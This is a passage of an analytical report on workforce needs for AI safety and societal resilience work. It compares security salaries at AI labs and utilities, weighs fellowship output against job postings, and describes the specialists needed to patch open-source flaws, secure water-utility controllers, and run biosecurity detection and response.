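| OpenAI | Data centres and computing clusters | $266,000–$445,000 |
| Anthropic | Staff devices and accounts | $320,000–$405,000 |
| EBMUD | Office and control-system networks | $157,000–$191,000 |
| City of El Paso | Water utility's systems | $77,000–$115,000 |

A new recruit at EBMUD starts at the bottom of the range and reaches the top after three and a half years. Anthropic's lower-paid job starts at about twice as much. The gap reflects differences in seniority as well as in what the employers can afford. Anthropic wants at least eight years of experience for the better-paid of its two posts and METR wants seven, while EBMUD requires two years, though it would prefer five years of work with firewalls. The figures also exclude OpenAI's shares and any pension from a public utility. Still, an experienced engineer in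 Oakland could probably double their salary without moving. El Paso's distance from the labs does little to help it keep engineers either, because OpenAI will let its engineer work remotely from anywhere in the United States.

The skills overlap only partly. EBMUD and OpenAI both want people who can secure networks that run partly in the cloud. EBMUD's ideal candidate has also worked with industrial control systems, a requirement that appears in none of the three lab adverts. An engineer who has spent a career on pumps and valves would benefit less from the labs' demand than a cloud security specialist, and would be easier for a utility to keep.

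METR pays unusually well for a nonprofit. On its *Careers* page, it promises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs, for researchers as well as engineers. It offered research staff between $285,548 and $503,116 (METR, 2026), whereas the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit in the same region, pays $170,000 to $230,000 for its *Senior Research Engineer* role.

Nonprofits that do resilience work appear to pay less still. SecureBio offered a starting salary of $130,000 to $150,000 for a *Metagenomics Scientist* to help detect new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in waste water and nasal swabs. Metagenomics experts have few openings at AI labs, so this gap may do little harm in hiring them. It may do more harm in hiring engineers. A nonprofit that runs an early-warning system of this kind offered $195,000 to $220,000 for a senior engineer to manage its cloud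 computers, and asked for no background in biology. METR offered $285,548 to $428,581 for a cloud engineer with eight years of experience, so its minimum was 30 per cent above the early-warning nonprofit's maximum.

These differences make it plausible that AI labs, and the nonprofits that match their pay, take security and infrastructure engineers whom resilience projects could have used. But nobody has traced where the labs' recruits came from or where they would otherwise have gone, so we don't know whether this happens. The labs posted 314 security jobs over three years, about two a week, which is too few to cause a shortage across the profession. The competition probably matters most for the much smaller group of security engineers who already care about the dangers of AI. A resilience nonprofit would look for its first security hire in this group, and the labs can offer these engineers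 more money for work that also reduces the danger.

### Occupations without a tag

The board's tags have no category for public health, physical engineering or running a utility. An epidemiologist's job might appear under research, policy or "other", and a job fitting air filters in hospitals might appear under operations or "other". Only 176 postings, or 4.8 per cent, were tagged "other", but there could be more of these jobs than that, since some would fall under the larger tags.

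Many of these jobs may be missing from the data. The analyst used only postings that the board classes as AI safety and security, and an employer that needs a water engineer may not think to advertise to people worried about AI. EBMUD's advert, for instance, appeared on a job board for water technology. The data can therefore show that the field wants security engineers, but a lack of postings for epidemiologists or plant operators wouldn't be evidence that demand for them is low.

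### Fellows compared with postings

Kairos and Constellation forecast that research fellows will make up 87 to 89 per cent of all fellows in 2026 (2,000 out of 2,300, or 2,500 out of 2,800). Research roles make up 43 per cent of job postings. On the face of it, research is about twice as common in training as in the jobs that follow.

Much of that gap comes from definitions. The research fellowships include policy programmes, so a fairer comparison would count postings tagged research, policy or both. There were 1,571 + 890 − 414 = 2,047 of these, or 56 per cent of the total. Many technical fellows could also take software engineering jobs, and adding that tag raises the share to about two-thirds. The gap then shrinks from about 45 percentage points to between 20 and 25. Some mismatch probably remains, because hardly any fellowships prepare people for operations, management, outreach or most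 security jobs.

The gap between researchers' share of trainees and their share of vacancies doesn't show how many people are missing, even if it is measured perfectly. Suppose that fellowships train 880 researchers and 120 other people, and that 43 per cent of vacancies are for researchers. If employers have 2,000 vacancies, there are 860 jobs for the 880 researchers, but only 120 trained candidates for the other 1,140 jobs. If employers have 200 vacancies, the shares are the same, but the 880 researchers compete for 86 jobs and the 120 other people are enough to fill the remaining 114.

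The actual numbers fall somewhere in between. The board carried about 1,200 postings a year, of which about 520 had a research tag and 700 did not. At the number of fellows forecast for 2026, there would be four or five research fellows for each research posting, and more than two non-research postings for each non-research fellow. This comparison is limited because it sets one year's fellows against a three-year average of postings, but it does suggest too many researchers and too few of everyone else. According to 80,000 Hours, the board's AI listings rose from 63 a month in 2023 to 105 a month in 2024. Many jobs also go to experienced people who have never done a fellowship.

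Job postings are also a poor measure of vacancies. METR's listings include a "General Expression of Interest" that dates from January 2023, and METR warns that it may not read the applications for some time. The analyst kept postings of this type in the data, though there are probably few of them. Other adverts cover several jobs, such as METR's single listing for its various research openings. Epoch AI points out that one advert for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. Employers also fill some jobs without advertising them on a public board, which is probably most common for senior and leadership posts.

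The number of qualified applicants per job is more direct evidence of a mismatch than the shares are. Kairos and Constellation report that research postings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while many other postings attract between none and five, even when hundreds of people apply. However, this report is based on the two organisations' own experience and what their contacts told them. Their standard for "qualified" also includes strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety, and an excellent hospital operations manager could lack both. Some of the shortage may therefore come from employers' requirements. Most of the affected jobs are also for generalists rather than security engineers or epidemiologists.

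### Experience as well as discipline

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Most of the conversations concerned technical research. The main complaint was that plenty of talented junior researchers were entering the field, but there were too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Even employers with money to spend held back from hiring. They looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute at once, and they relied on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would use up supervision they couldn't spare.

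Labs separate research on safety methods from building those methods into products. The product work requires years of engineering experience, which a ten-week fellowship can't replace, and labs fill most of these posts from their existing staff. Interviewees also thought that AI was raising the standard for engineers. Senior engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code, whereas juniors often accept it and create problems that somebody has to fix later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

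The interviews summarise impressions from organisations that MATS chose, and MATS has an interest in how employers see its fellows. A survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations was more encouraging about jobs outside technical research. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that talent or one to three years of relevant experience can be enough for these jobs, combined with a BlueDot course or a fellowship. Barnes was writing for job hunters, whom 80,000 Hours wants to encourage, but the two findings need not conflict. A research team whose leaders have no time to supervise needs someone independent, while a policy team may be able to use a capable person with two years in government. Jobs for people with one to nine years of experience dominate the board, but the listings don't show everyone employers want to hire, because 80,000 Hours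 often hears from employers who want much more experienced people and don't advertise for them.

A shortage of experience can look like a shortage of the right disciplines, which matters for the mismatch hypothesis. More security fellowships would not by themselves produce an engineer with the eight years of experience that Anthropic wants. An engineer who already has that experience, from a bank or a hospital, might need only the AI safety context. The leaders in Barnes's survey had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Security engineers and public-health experts were not on the list, though most of these leaders run organisations that would have little use for an epidemiologist.

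MATS Research identified one gap relevant to putting measures into practice. Employers filling governance jobs wanted people who had worked in government, but many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, what powers regulators have or how officials make policy. Interviewees thought people learn this mostly on the job, by building relationships with opponents, accepting partial victories and working out when a proposal has a chance. They recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which they considered far more useful than having fellows write policy projects on their own.

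## Which occupations does resilience work need?

Job adverts mostly describe work that AI safety organisations already do. The second link in the mismatch hypothesis concerns resilience work, much of which nobody in the field has started, so it makes more sense to start with particular tasks and ask who would do them.

| Task | Who does it | Experience needed | Who can decide to act |
|---|---|---|---|
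| Repairing open-source software | Security engineers and the software's maintainers | Close knowledge of the code and of how attackers would use a flaw | Maintainers accept a repair; each user installs it |
| Defending a water utility | Control-system engineers, contractors, plant operators | Work with industrial controllers; running the plant by hand | The utility's managers and operators |
| Stockpiling protective equipment | Buyers, logistics managers, respirator specialists | Large purchases, storage, fitting masks to workers | Owners of the stock, employers, governments |
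| Detecting new pathogens | Laboratory scientists, metagenomics experts, software engineers | Preparing samples and interpreting genetic sequences | Public-health agencies |
| Screening DNA orders | Biologists, software engineers, customer-verification staff | Recognising dangerous sequences; checking identities | The DNA company; legislators can require screening |
| Responding to a biological incident | Emergency-response and public-health managers | At least five years, plus contacts in government | Public-health and emergency agencies |

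The experience listed for incident response comes from a job advert. For most other tasks, it comes from descriptions of the work, and employers might accept less. The table omits machine-learning researchers because they rarely carry out these tasks, although they build some of the tools.

### Repairing open-source software

Banks, cloud providers and electronics makers depend on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Each project has a few maintainers, often volunteers, who decide what goes into the code. AI models have recently made it easy to find flaws in this software, and most of the effort now comes after a flaw is found.

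Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 5,276 confirmed, distinct flaws and 217 repairs in Anthropic's public register. The true number of repairs is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

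Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the steps between finding a flaw and repairing it. A security engineer reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a repair already exists and reports it to the maintainers, who then design one. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 reported flaws that an AI model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent deserved that rating. Without this review, maintainers would have treated more than a third of the reports as more urgent than they were.

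Some maintainers have already had to sort through unchecked reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing and analysed 34 of them, of which 19 described no vulnerability. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. By the project's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, about one report in ten over the past year led to a published vulnerability. The rest still took up an experienced engineer's time, sometimes more than the real ones did, because it can be harder to prove that a flaw is harmless than that it is dangerous.

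Reports seem to lead to repairs more often when the people who send them have done this work first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial by GitHub and Microsoft on six open-source projects. An AI system flagged 9,791 possible flaws. After automatic sorting, seven researchers checked the remainder by hand, taking about two days per project, and sent the maintainers 99 reports with suggested repairs. By mid-November the maintainers had fixed 55. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes similar work that led to 38 accepted repairs to Linux. The rates of 56 and 64 per cent are far above Glasswing's 4 per cent, but the comparison is loose because the trials were small and the six projects already had funding for security work.

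The security company Trail of Bits assigned more people to the repairs themselves. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) covers a week in which dozens of its engineers, backed by OpenAI, worked with the maintainers of 19 projects. The engineers proposed 64 changes, and maintainers had accepted 37 when the company published its account. Some of these were tests and features that maintainers had wanted for a while. The company's later running tally, *Issues found*, shows 466 accepted repairs from 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases.

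A repair then has to reach the computers that run the software. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites an IBM and Red Hat estimate that a hypothetical flaw in a common Java tool could affect 285,000 applications. Fixing them could take 5.7 million hours of engineering, or 20 hours for each application. Staff at each organisation would have to find the affected system, test the update and install it.

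### A flaw at a small water utility

At a water utility, those 20 hours involve pumps and drinking water. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit control systems at more than 30 utilities in Minnesota (Help Net Security, *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities*, 2026). Their targets included programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that operate pumps and valves. The attacks may not have involved AI, but a utility would need the same people to deal with attackers who used it.

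An imaginary town of 3,000 people draws its water from two wells. A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs the pumps and adds the chlorine. The town employs two plant operators and a manager, none of them a security specialist. An outside contractor, known as an integrator, installed the controls and comes when something breaks. Many small and rural utilities outsource this work, according to WaterISAC's *Cybersecurity Fundamentals Small System Compendium* (2024), a guide from the US water industry's centre for sharing security information.

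A security researcher, perhaps using an AI model, discovers that anyone who can reach the PLC can load a new program onto it without a password. If no defender is looking for such flaws, an attacker may find this one first.

A control-system engineer then has to confirm the flaw on a spare PLC, because testing the live one could stop the pumps. The engineer also works out what the flaw would allow, since blanking an operator's screen is a nuisance but changing the chlorine dose could make people ill. Without this engineer, the manufacturer gets another unconfirmed report and may give it low priority.

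Normally only the manufacturer can change the software inside a PLC, so its own engineers have to write any patch. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026) describes a critical flaw in Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers that has no available patch. The flaw lets attackers bypass the login, and attackers linked to Iran have exploited it. A utility with one of these controllers needs someone who can separate it from other networks.

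When a patch exists, a town can apply it only if someone knows the town owns the affected model. Records can be incomplete, so that person may be an operator who has worked there for years. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), warned after the July attacks about mobile-network modems that operators and contractors had installed and perhaps never documented.

The integrator next loads the patch and a copy of the town's own program onto a spare PLC and checks that the pumps would still start when the tank runs low. Without this test, the town finds out whether the patch works only on the live system. The test also requires a good copy of the program, and WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) advises utilities to keep one themselves. If only the integrator has a copy, and 30 other towns are calling at the same time, the town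 cannot rebuild its controls.

Installing the patch might put the PLC out of service for an hour or two, and the plant manager has to choose when. A tank of water that would last 20 hours on a January night might last four on a hot July evening, with less to spare for a fire. Utilities often switch off automatic updates on control equipment, which leaves the timing to them. During the Minnesota attacks, local operators were responsible for deciding whether to take equipment offline, while state agencies helped them, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. The integrator's tested patch goes uninstalled unless someone with that responsibility agrees to a date.

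The integrator installs the patch while an operator runs the pumps by hand and tests the water. An integrator working alone could be left with a failed controller and no water going into the tank. Manual operation kept most of the utilities affected by cyberattacks running in July, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. In the city of Braham, however, the attack shut down the well and treatment plant until operators restored them.

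A research fellowship might train the person who finds the flaw, and perhaps the engineer who confirms it. The other workers needed come from manufacturers, contractors and the water industry. Many utilities could also become much safer without anyone discovering a new flaw. In July, CISA advised taking PLCs off the public internet, changing default passwords and accepting connections only from known computers. These steps require someone to visit the pump house and someone to approve the work.

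### Equipment, pathogens and DNA orders

Coefficient Giving's staff listed ten biosecurity projects, each with a target. The target for protective equipment is for at least three countries, with a combined population of at least 500 million, to hold enough respirators by the end of 2027 to protect all their critical workers for six months. Somebody has to decide who counts as a critical worker, negotiate with manufacturers, find warehouses, replace masks before they deteriorate and make sure that they fit. These are jobs for buyers, logistics managers and occupational-health specialists.

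Biosecurity organisations have advertised for such people in *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter in which they share news and vacancies. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on pandemic defences, wanted programme officers for respiratory protection. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sought contractors who knew about protective equipment, supply chains or how to design crisis exercises.

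Engineers would be the natural leads for three of Coefficient's ten projects. Two of these would produce instructions for untrained households, one for turning a bedroom into a cleanroom and one for making a respirator from household materials. The cleanroom and the respirator should each cut airborne particles at least a thousandfold. In quick tests, a cleanroom made with tape and towels achieved about a thirtyfold cut in the particle sizes that are hardest to filter. The two figures are for different particles, but the remaining work calls for people who understand airflow and filters. The third project is a sensor that tells people whether their cleanroom or respirator is working. Existing particle counters typically cost thousands of dollars. The new one should cost less than a dollar, or have a proven route to rapid production in a crisis, so the team needs someone who has put electronics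 into mass production.

The rest of the list covers food reserves, policy on mirror life, tests of safeguards at DNA and AI companies, demonstrations for policymakers, publicity and recruitment. None of the ten is mainly a machine-learning research project.

Detecting a new pathogen requires more science. Laboratory scientists prepare and sequence each sample. Software then searches the results for anything unusual, though better software helps little if the laboratory has spoiled the sample. A metagenomics expert judges whether an odd sequence is a new virus or a contaminated sample. When Blueprint invited proposals on detection in July, it asked for work on sample preparation and modelling as well as computational methods.

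In DNA screening, software can flag a suspicious order, but a biologist decides whether the match matters, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. Checking the customer is closer to the work of a bank's compliance department. The philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio has paid two organisations to develop a standard for these checks that outsiders can audit. It also set up BioTrust, a start-up that was hiring a credentialling lead for verifying the users of AI models, a similar task outside resilience work.

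Each DNA company decides what it will ship, and hiring excellent biologists gives it no power over a competitor that doesn't screen orders. In mid-2026 the heads of major AI companies joined DNA providers and security experts in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

### Responding to an incident

Detecting a pathogen early achieves little unless somebody acts on the warning. SecureBio runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), the early-warning project behind the metagenomics job described earlier. In 2025 it sought an *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response*, at a salary of about $130,000 to $170,000. The person hired would decide in advance what should happen at each level of alarm, arrange for outside organisations to confirm worrying results, run exercises and draft public messages that admit uncertainty. They would also coordinate the whole response in a real emergency.

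In one job advert, SecureBio asked for at least five years in emergency response, public-health preparedness or biosecurity, and an advanced degree in a related field. Candidates also needed practical experience of outbreaks or other biological incidents, and existing relationships inside the US agencies responsible for them. Those relationships are useful because an official who gets a call about an unusual genetic sequence in a city's waste water is more likely to act if they already know the caller. This is only one advert, and employers often hire people who don't meet every requirement.

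The job also required skill in coordinating independent organisations, even without formal authority over them. SecureBio can raise an alarm, but it cannot close schools, release a government stockpile or order anyone to isolate. A cyberattack creates a similar problem. In July, Minnesota's information-technology agency coordinated its response with state bodies for public safety, health and pollution, three federal agencies and the utilities themselves. Whoever coordinates such a response has to know beforehand what each organisation is able and allowed to do.

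### Knowledge, projects and authority

All these tasks require specialist knowledge, such as how a new program will affect a chlorine pump. They also need someone who can run a project, which means choosing a goal, raising money, recruiting people and keeping them to a schedule. Finally, they need someone with the authority to act, which may come from the law, as when a health agency orders people to isolate, or from a job, as when a plant manager shuts down a pump.

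Programmes for generalists, such as the residency that Kairos and Constellation ran in 2026, prepare people to run projects. Training more generalists would help where a promising project has no leader. It would not increase the number of control-system engineers or give anyone the right to take a treatment plant offline. A generalist can try to hire an engineer and persuade the plant manager to allow the shutdown, but the project stops if no engineer is available or the manager refuses.

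For some projects on Coefficient's list, the author seems right that a lack of technical expertise rarely holds the work back. A team that knew nothing about filtration could pay a laboratory to test homemade respirators, then publish the results without anyone's permission. By a rough count, five of the ten projects could meet their targets without a government or company agreeing to do anything: the two sets of household instructions, the sensor, the publicity and the recruitment. The other five depend at least partly on governments holding stocks, passing rules or attending briefings, or on companies fixing the weaknesses that testers find. Private stockpiles are a partial exception, though employers would still have to get the respirators to their workers. The list is a recruiting appeal, so it probably favours projects that newcomers can lead. The share of projects that need no outside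 consent is therefore likely to be lower across resilience work as a whole.

Authority to change the code affects how quickly flaws are patched, even when everyone has the necessary skills. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a code-scanning product in 2026, customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says much of the difference arose because companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers. The flaws may also have differed in severity, so authority is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

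This kind of authority comes from a position or a law, so no course can teach it. A plant manager who leaves to join an AI safety nonprofit keeps the knowledge but loses the power to schedule a shutdown. For work inside utilities and hospitals, supporting specialists in their current jobs may therefore be better than recruiting them into AI safety.

### Where machine learning comes in

Machine-learning research is most useful to resilience work where people have more data than they can read, and source code is the clearest case. Several members of the Microsoft team behind the system in the GitHub trial came from Team Atlanta, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Team Atlanta won a $29.5 million contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, with a system that found and patched real flaws in open-source software without human direction. Bengio and colleagues mention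 Google's Big Sleep system, which reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting a previously unknown flaw in 2025.

AI models can save experts a lot of time. During Trail of Bits' week of repairs, an OpenAI model set up a laboratory for fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input until something breaks) in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks. Many of Glasswing's partners also use the project's model to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

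GitHub sells a tool that suggests fixes for security alerts. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), GitHub vice-president Marcelo Oliveira says users of an earlier version cleared old alerts at four times the rate of people working without it, though this is the seller's own figure. Oliveira also recommends that security teams rank old alerts by danger before asking for fixes, and customers still decide which fixes to accept.

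Experience in a particular trade can improve the tools used in resilience work. Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, used to build products that control who may log in to a system and what they may do there. He explains in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026) that this background heavily influenced the first instructions for his team's AI auditing tool. The tool started with flaws in logins and permissions. Language models are good at noticing when one part of a program has an access check that a similar part lacks.

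In biosecurity, screening software that looks for known dangerous sequences may miss a gene that does the same harm with an unfamiliar sequence. Sentinel Bio has funded Fourth Eon Bio to build tools that screen for what a sequence does, and machine learning is well suited to predicting function from sequence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has published research on using AI to help check customers who order DNA. Early-warning systems need models that can learn what a city's wastewater normally contains and detect anything unusual.

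Someone who learned to train and test neural networks at ARENA could contribute to work like this, using genetic sequences or source code instead of a chatbot's answers. They would still need laboratory staff to provide usable sequencing data and a biologist to determine which of the model's alarms were real.

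## Are the specialists available, and can they get in?

The third link in the mismatch hypothesis is that specialists don't enter resilience work on their own. One possible reason is that the wider economy has too few security engineers and epidemiologists, so even a resilience project that recruits well would struggle to hire them. Another is that there are plenty, some of them keen to help, but AI safety employers turn them away.

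A hospital can be understaffed because it has no budget for a security engineer or because it cannot find one, so surveys of understaffing need careful reading. Only the second problem should concern a resilience nonprofit with money to hire. Where employers lack funded posts, trained people may be looking for work.

### Security engineers

The staffing company CyberSN counted 235,786 cybersecurity jobs advertised in the United States from January to September 2026 (*Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September*, 2026). That was 26.4 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest total in the four years of the count. But 2025 was an unusually strong year, and Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) puts the drop since 2024 at about 4 per cent.

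Adverts for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weak points, fell by nearly half in a year. Since 2023, the share of adverts for engineers and analysts who run an organisation's defences has fallen from 47.1 to 41.5 per cent, while the shares for compliance staff and lawyers have risen. Even so, employers advertised roughly 98,000 of these defensive jobs in nine months. Hiring 500 such people for the resilience portfolio would add about half of one per cent to demand. An employer hiring so few people can usually find them even in a tight market if it pays the going rate, which AI labs have pushed up for some engineers.

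Job adverts show what employers ask for, but not whom they find. The best evidence of a real shortage of people comes from CyberSeek (2025), a US labour-market database, which estimated in June 2025 that the supply of cybersecurity workers was 74 per cent of demand. Openings had risen by 57,000, according to NIST's *New CyberSeek Updates Reveal 57,000 Increase in Cybersecurity Job Openings* (2025). However, both figures date from the boom year, and CyberSeek describes demand as employers' perceived needs, which may exceed the number of workers they have the money to hire.

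Security staff often blame understaffing on a lack of money. ISC2 (2025), a professional association, surveyed 16,029 of them, and 36 per cent reported budget cuts while 24 per cent reported layoffs. According to ITPro's *Cyber budget cuts are slowing down*, a third of the respondents said their organisations lacked the resources to staff their teams adequately, and 29 per cent said they couldn't afford people with the right skills. In a 2026 survey of 1,800 people by ISACA, another professional body, 55 per cent called their security teams underfunded, according to Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink*.

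In the ISC2 survey, 59 per cent of respondents also reported critical or significant skills shortages. MeriTalk reported that ISC2 then declined for the first time to estimate the global shortage of workers, because respondents thought missing skills mattered more than missing staff. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that teams lack the right skills at 60 per cent of organisations. SANS sells training and ISC2 sells certification, so both gain when employers see the problem as a lack of skills.

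Still, some of the complaints are specific enough to be useful. 47 per cent of ISACA's respondents named incident response as the largest skills gap among recent graduates. A resilience project could probably find a general security analyst easily in 2026. Someone who has restored a hospital's network after an attack would be much harder to find, and training more analysts wouldn't help for years.

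### Government staff after the cuts

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, employed about 3,300 people in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. IBTimes UK reported in *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* that about 600 of those who left took a single buyout offer. In a November 2025 memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive, the agency's acting director told staff that about 40 per cent of posts in key areas were vacant. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that the departures had especially affected state coordinators and regional advisers, who deal directly with water and power companies.

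The government had laid off many of the people who held these jobs or paid them to go, so the 40 per cent vacancy rate is weak evidence that qualified people did not want the work. The government's later hiring drive is a better test of supply. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said he wanted about 600 recruits. By September roughly 250 people had tentative offers and were waiting for a start date, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Security clearances were holding them up, and the CISA offices that handle clearances were overworked.

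Candidates evidently came forward once the US government had posts to offer. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that CISA had added more than 200 people by 25 November and expected over 400 more. A separate federal scheme, the US Tech Force, had hired nearly 500 engineers from private companies in under a year. It is less clear whether the new recruits can replace the expertise that left. CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in mid-November than in January 2025, and one congressman has warned that former employees will be hard to win back after officials publicly criticised the agency.

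Public health shows the same pattern. Congress kept the 2026 budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) almost unchanged, at about $9.1 billion. Yet by May the CDC had about 3,600 fewer staff than in autumn 2024, a fall of 28 per cent, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). Neither a shortage of epidemiologists nor a smaller budget explains a fall of that size.

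About 80 per cent of the CDC's domestic funding goes to state and local partners, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*, so trouble at the agency quickly reaches them. Dallas County, for example, laid off 11 full-time and 10 part-time workers in disease surveillance and child vaccination in 2025 after the federal government withdrew grants, according to The Nation's Health. A judge temporarily blocked the withdrawal, but too late to save the jobs.

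CIDRAP's *State, local public health officials grapple with fallout from funding, job cuts* describes a cycle in which local health departments receive money during an emergency and lose it afterwards. Their workforce grew by 19 per cent between 2019 and 2022, and NACCHO, the association of local health officials, thinks short-term pandemic funding was the likely cause. A later NACCHO survey found that 19 per cent of all departments, and nearly 40 per cent of large ones, lost jobs in 2023. The United States has therefore trained many public-health workers whom it no longer employs in public health.

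More public-health workers may leave their jobs. The de Beaumont Foundation's *PH WINS Pulse Check* (2026) surveyed state and local public-health staff in March 2026 and found that one in four planned to leave their organisation within a year. Of those planning to leave, 42 per cent, or about one in ten of all staff surveyed, wanted a job outside public health. Another 15 per cent wanted to stay in public health but work outside government, which is roughly what a biosecurity nonprofit offers.

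People who say they will leave often stay, and only 36 per cent of the sample replied. Among those planning to leave, 22 per cent cited job instability, twice the share in 2024, while 79 per cent of all staff named their benefits as a top reason for staying. Somebody leaving an insecure job may not see a nonprofit funded by two-year grants as much of an improvement.

### Plant operators and go-betweens

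None of these surveys covers the people who run water and power plants. CISA's memo is one indirect sign of how available they are, since it listed industrial control systems among the high-demand subjects it wanted universities to teach. But operators are most useful to resilience work in their current jobs, so it matters more whether their employers will give them time for it.

A biosecurity workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in March 2026 also identified a shortage of people who work across government and industry. Its participants, who came from policy, the military, universities and industry, regarded partnerships between government and companies as the main feature of the US response to biological threats. Yet *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a "near absence of human capital working at the public-private intersection".

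The workshop summary suggests why such people are valuable. Companies care about speed, growth and protecting their inventions, while agencies think about deterrence and national security over decades. Classification rules also keep companies from data they would need to develop defences. Someone who has worked on both sides can explain each to the other, and the participants wanted more people to move between them. This is the judgement of one meeting and is not supported by a headcount. The hosts also belong to a group of laboratories that the summary praises for bridging the same gap.

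If the judgement is right, the shortage is of people who have worked in both government and industry, whatever their discipline. A microbiologist who has spent 20 years in a university lacks this experience as much as a machine-learning researcher does. The cuts might even increase the supply, because a CISA adviser who takes a job at a power company has then worked in both. But the cuts might equally end the government careers of people who would have become go-betweens later.

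### How experienced applicants fare

Specialists who are free to move still have to persuade an employer to hire them. A 2026 interview study of entry into AI safety covered 18 experienced professionals trying to join the field and seven people who run its organisations or match candidates to jobs. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields including technology, policy, law, consulting, government, healthcare and education. Two interviewees, one from government and one from international policy, knew of groups of colleagues who were considering the same move. Several people linked this interest to recent job losses in government, charities and large technology companies.

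Thirteen described the switch as the most complicated of their careers. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. That was more than they would have expected for a higher-level job in another industry. Another found after weeks of tests that the final interviewer wasn't familiar with their earlier submission. Seven eventually could no longer justify the effort.

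Five of the professionals were already starting something of their own instead, and three were considering it. A specialist who gives up on AI safety and sets up a consultancy to help hospitals prepare for cyberattacks may do a lot for resilience. But the resilience portfolio won't grow unless somebody in AI safety funds the work.

The study is better evidence of how people fail to get in than of how often they fail. Most of the professionals volunteered after reading the same team's earlier article on the subject, which probably attracted people with complaints. The interviewers didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. They also didn't seek out resilience specialists, so a control-system engineer might find it easier or harder to get in than a consultant would.

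Employers also struggle to screen applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post in special projects. Reported times at this stage ranged from 30 seconds to five minutes per candidate, so reading them all would take from just under six hours to 56. But 30 seconds is too short to learn what an unfamiliar public-health job involved. AI systems wrote some applications, and others matched the advert too exactly to be true. One recruiter spoke by phone to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs.

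### Hundreds of applicants, hardly any qualified

In the interview study, one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. Kairos and Constellation report that posts outside research often yield at most five qualified applicants, but this lower figure includes only people who have AI safety context and commitment to the mission as well as general competence.

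Suppose that 670 people apply for a post and 20 of them could do the work. If one in ten of those 20 has the context the employer requires, the employer sees two qualified applicants and concludes that talent is scarce. The other 18 are told that the field needs people, but see employers reject capable applicants. Both views are accurate. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody has published the real proportion, which would show how much of the shortage comes from requiring that context.

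The requirement can't explain every rejection. One organisation reported that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. Some experienced applicants who blame their rejection on the field's insularity may have been weaker than the person who got the job.

Employers have a reasonable case for wanting people who already know the field in some posts. Kairos and Constellation argue that an experienced outsider can usually handle finance, legal or personnel work, but that running programmes and managing talent require someone who can notice which opportunities are worth pursuing, and a newcomer will miss good ones. A programme manager who has wide discretion but no view on which dangers matter most could spend a year on the wrong project.

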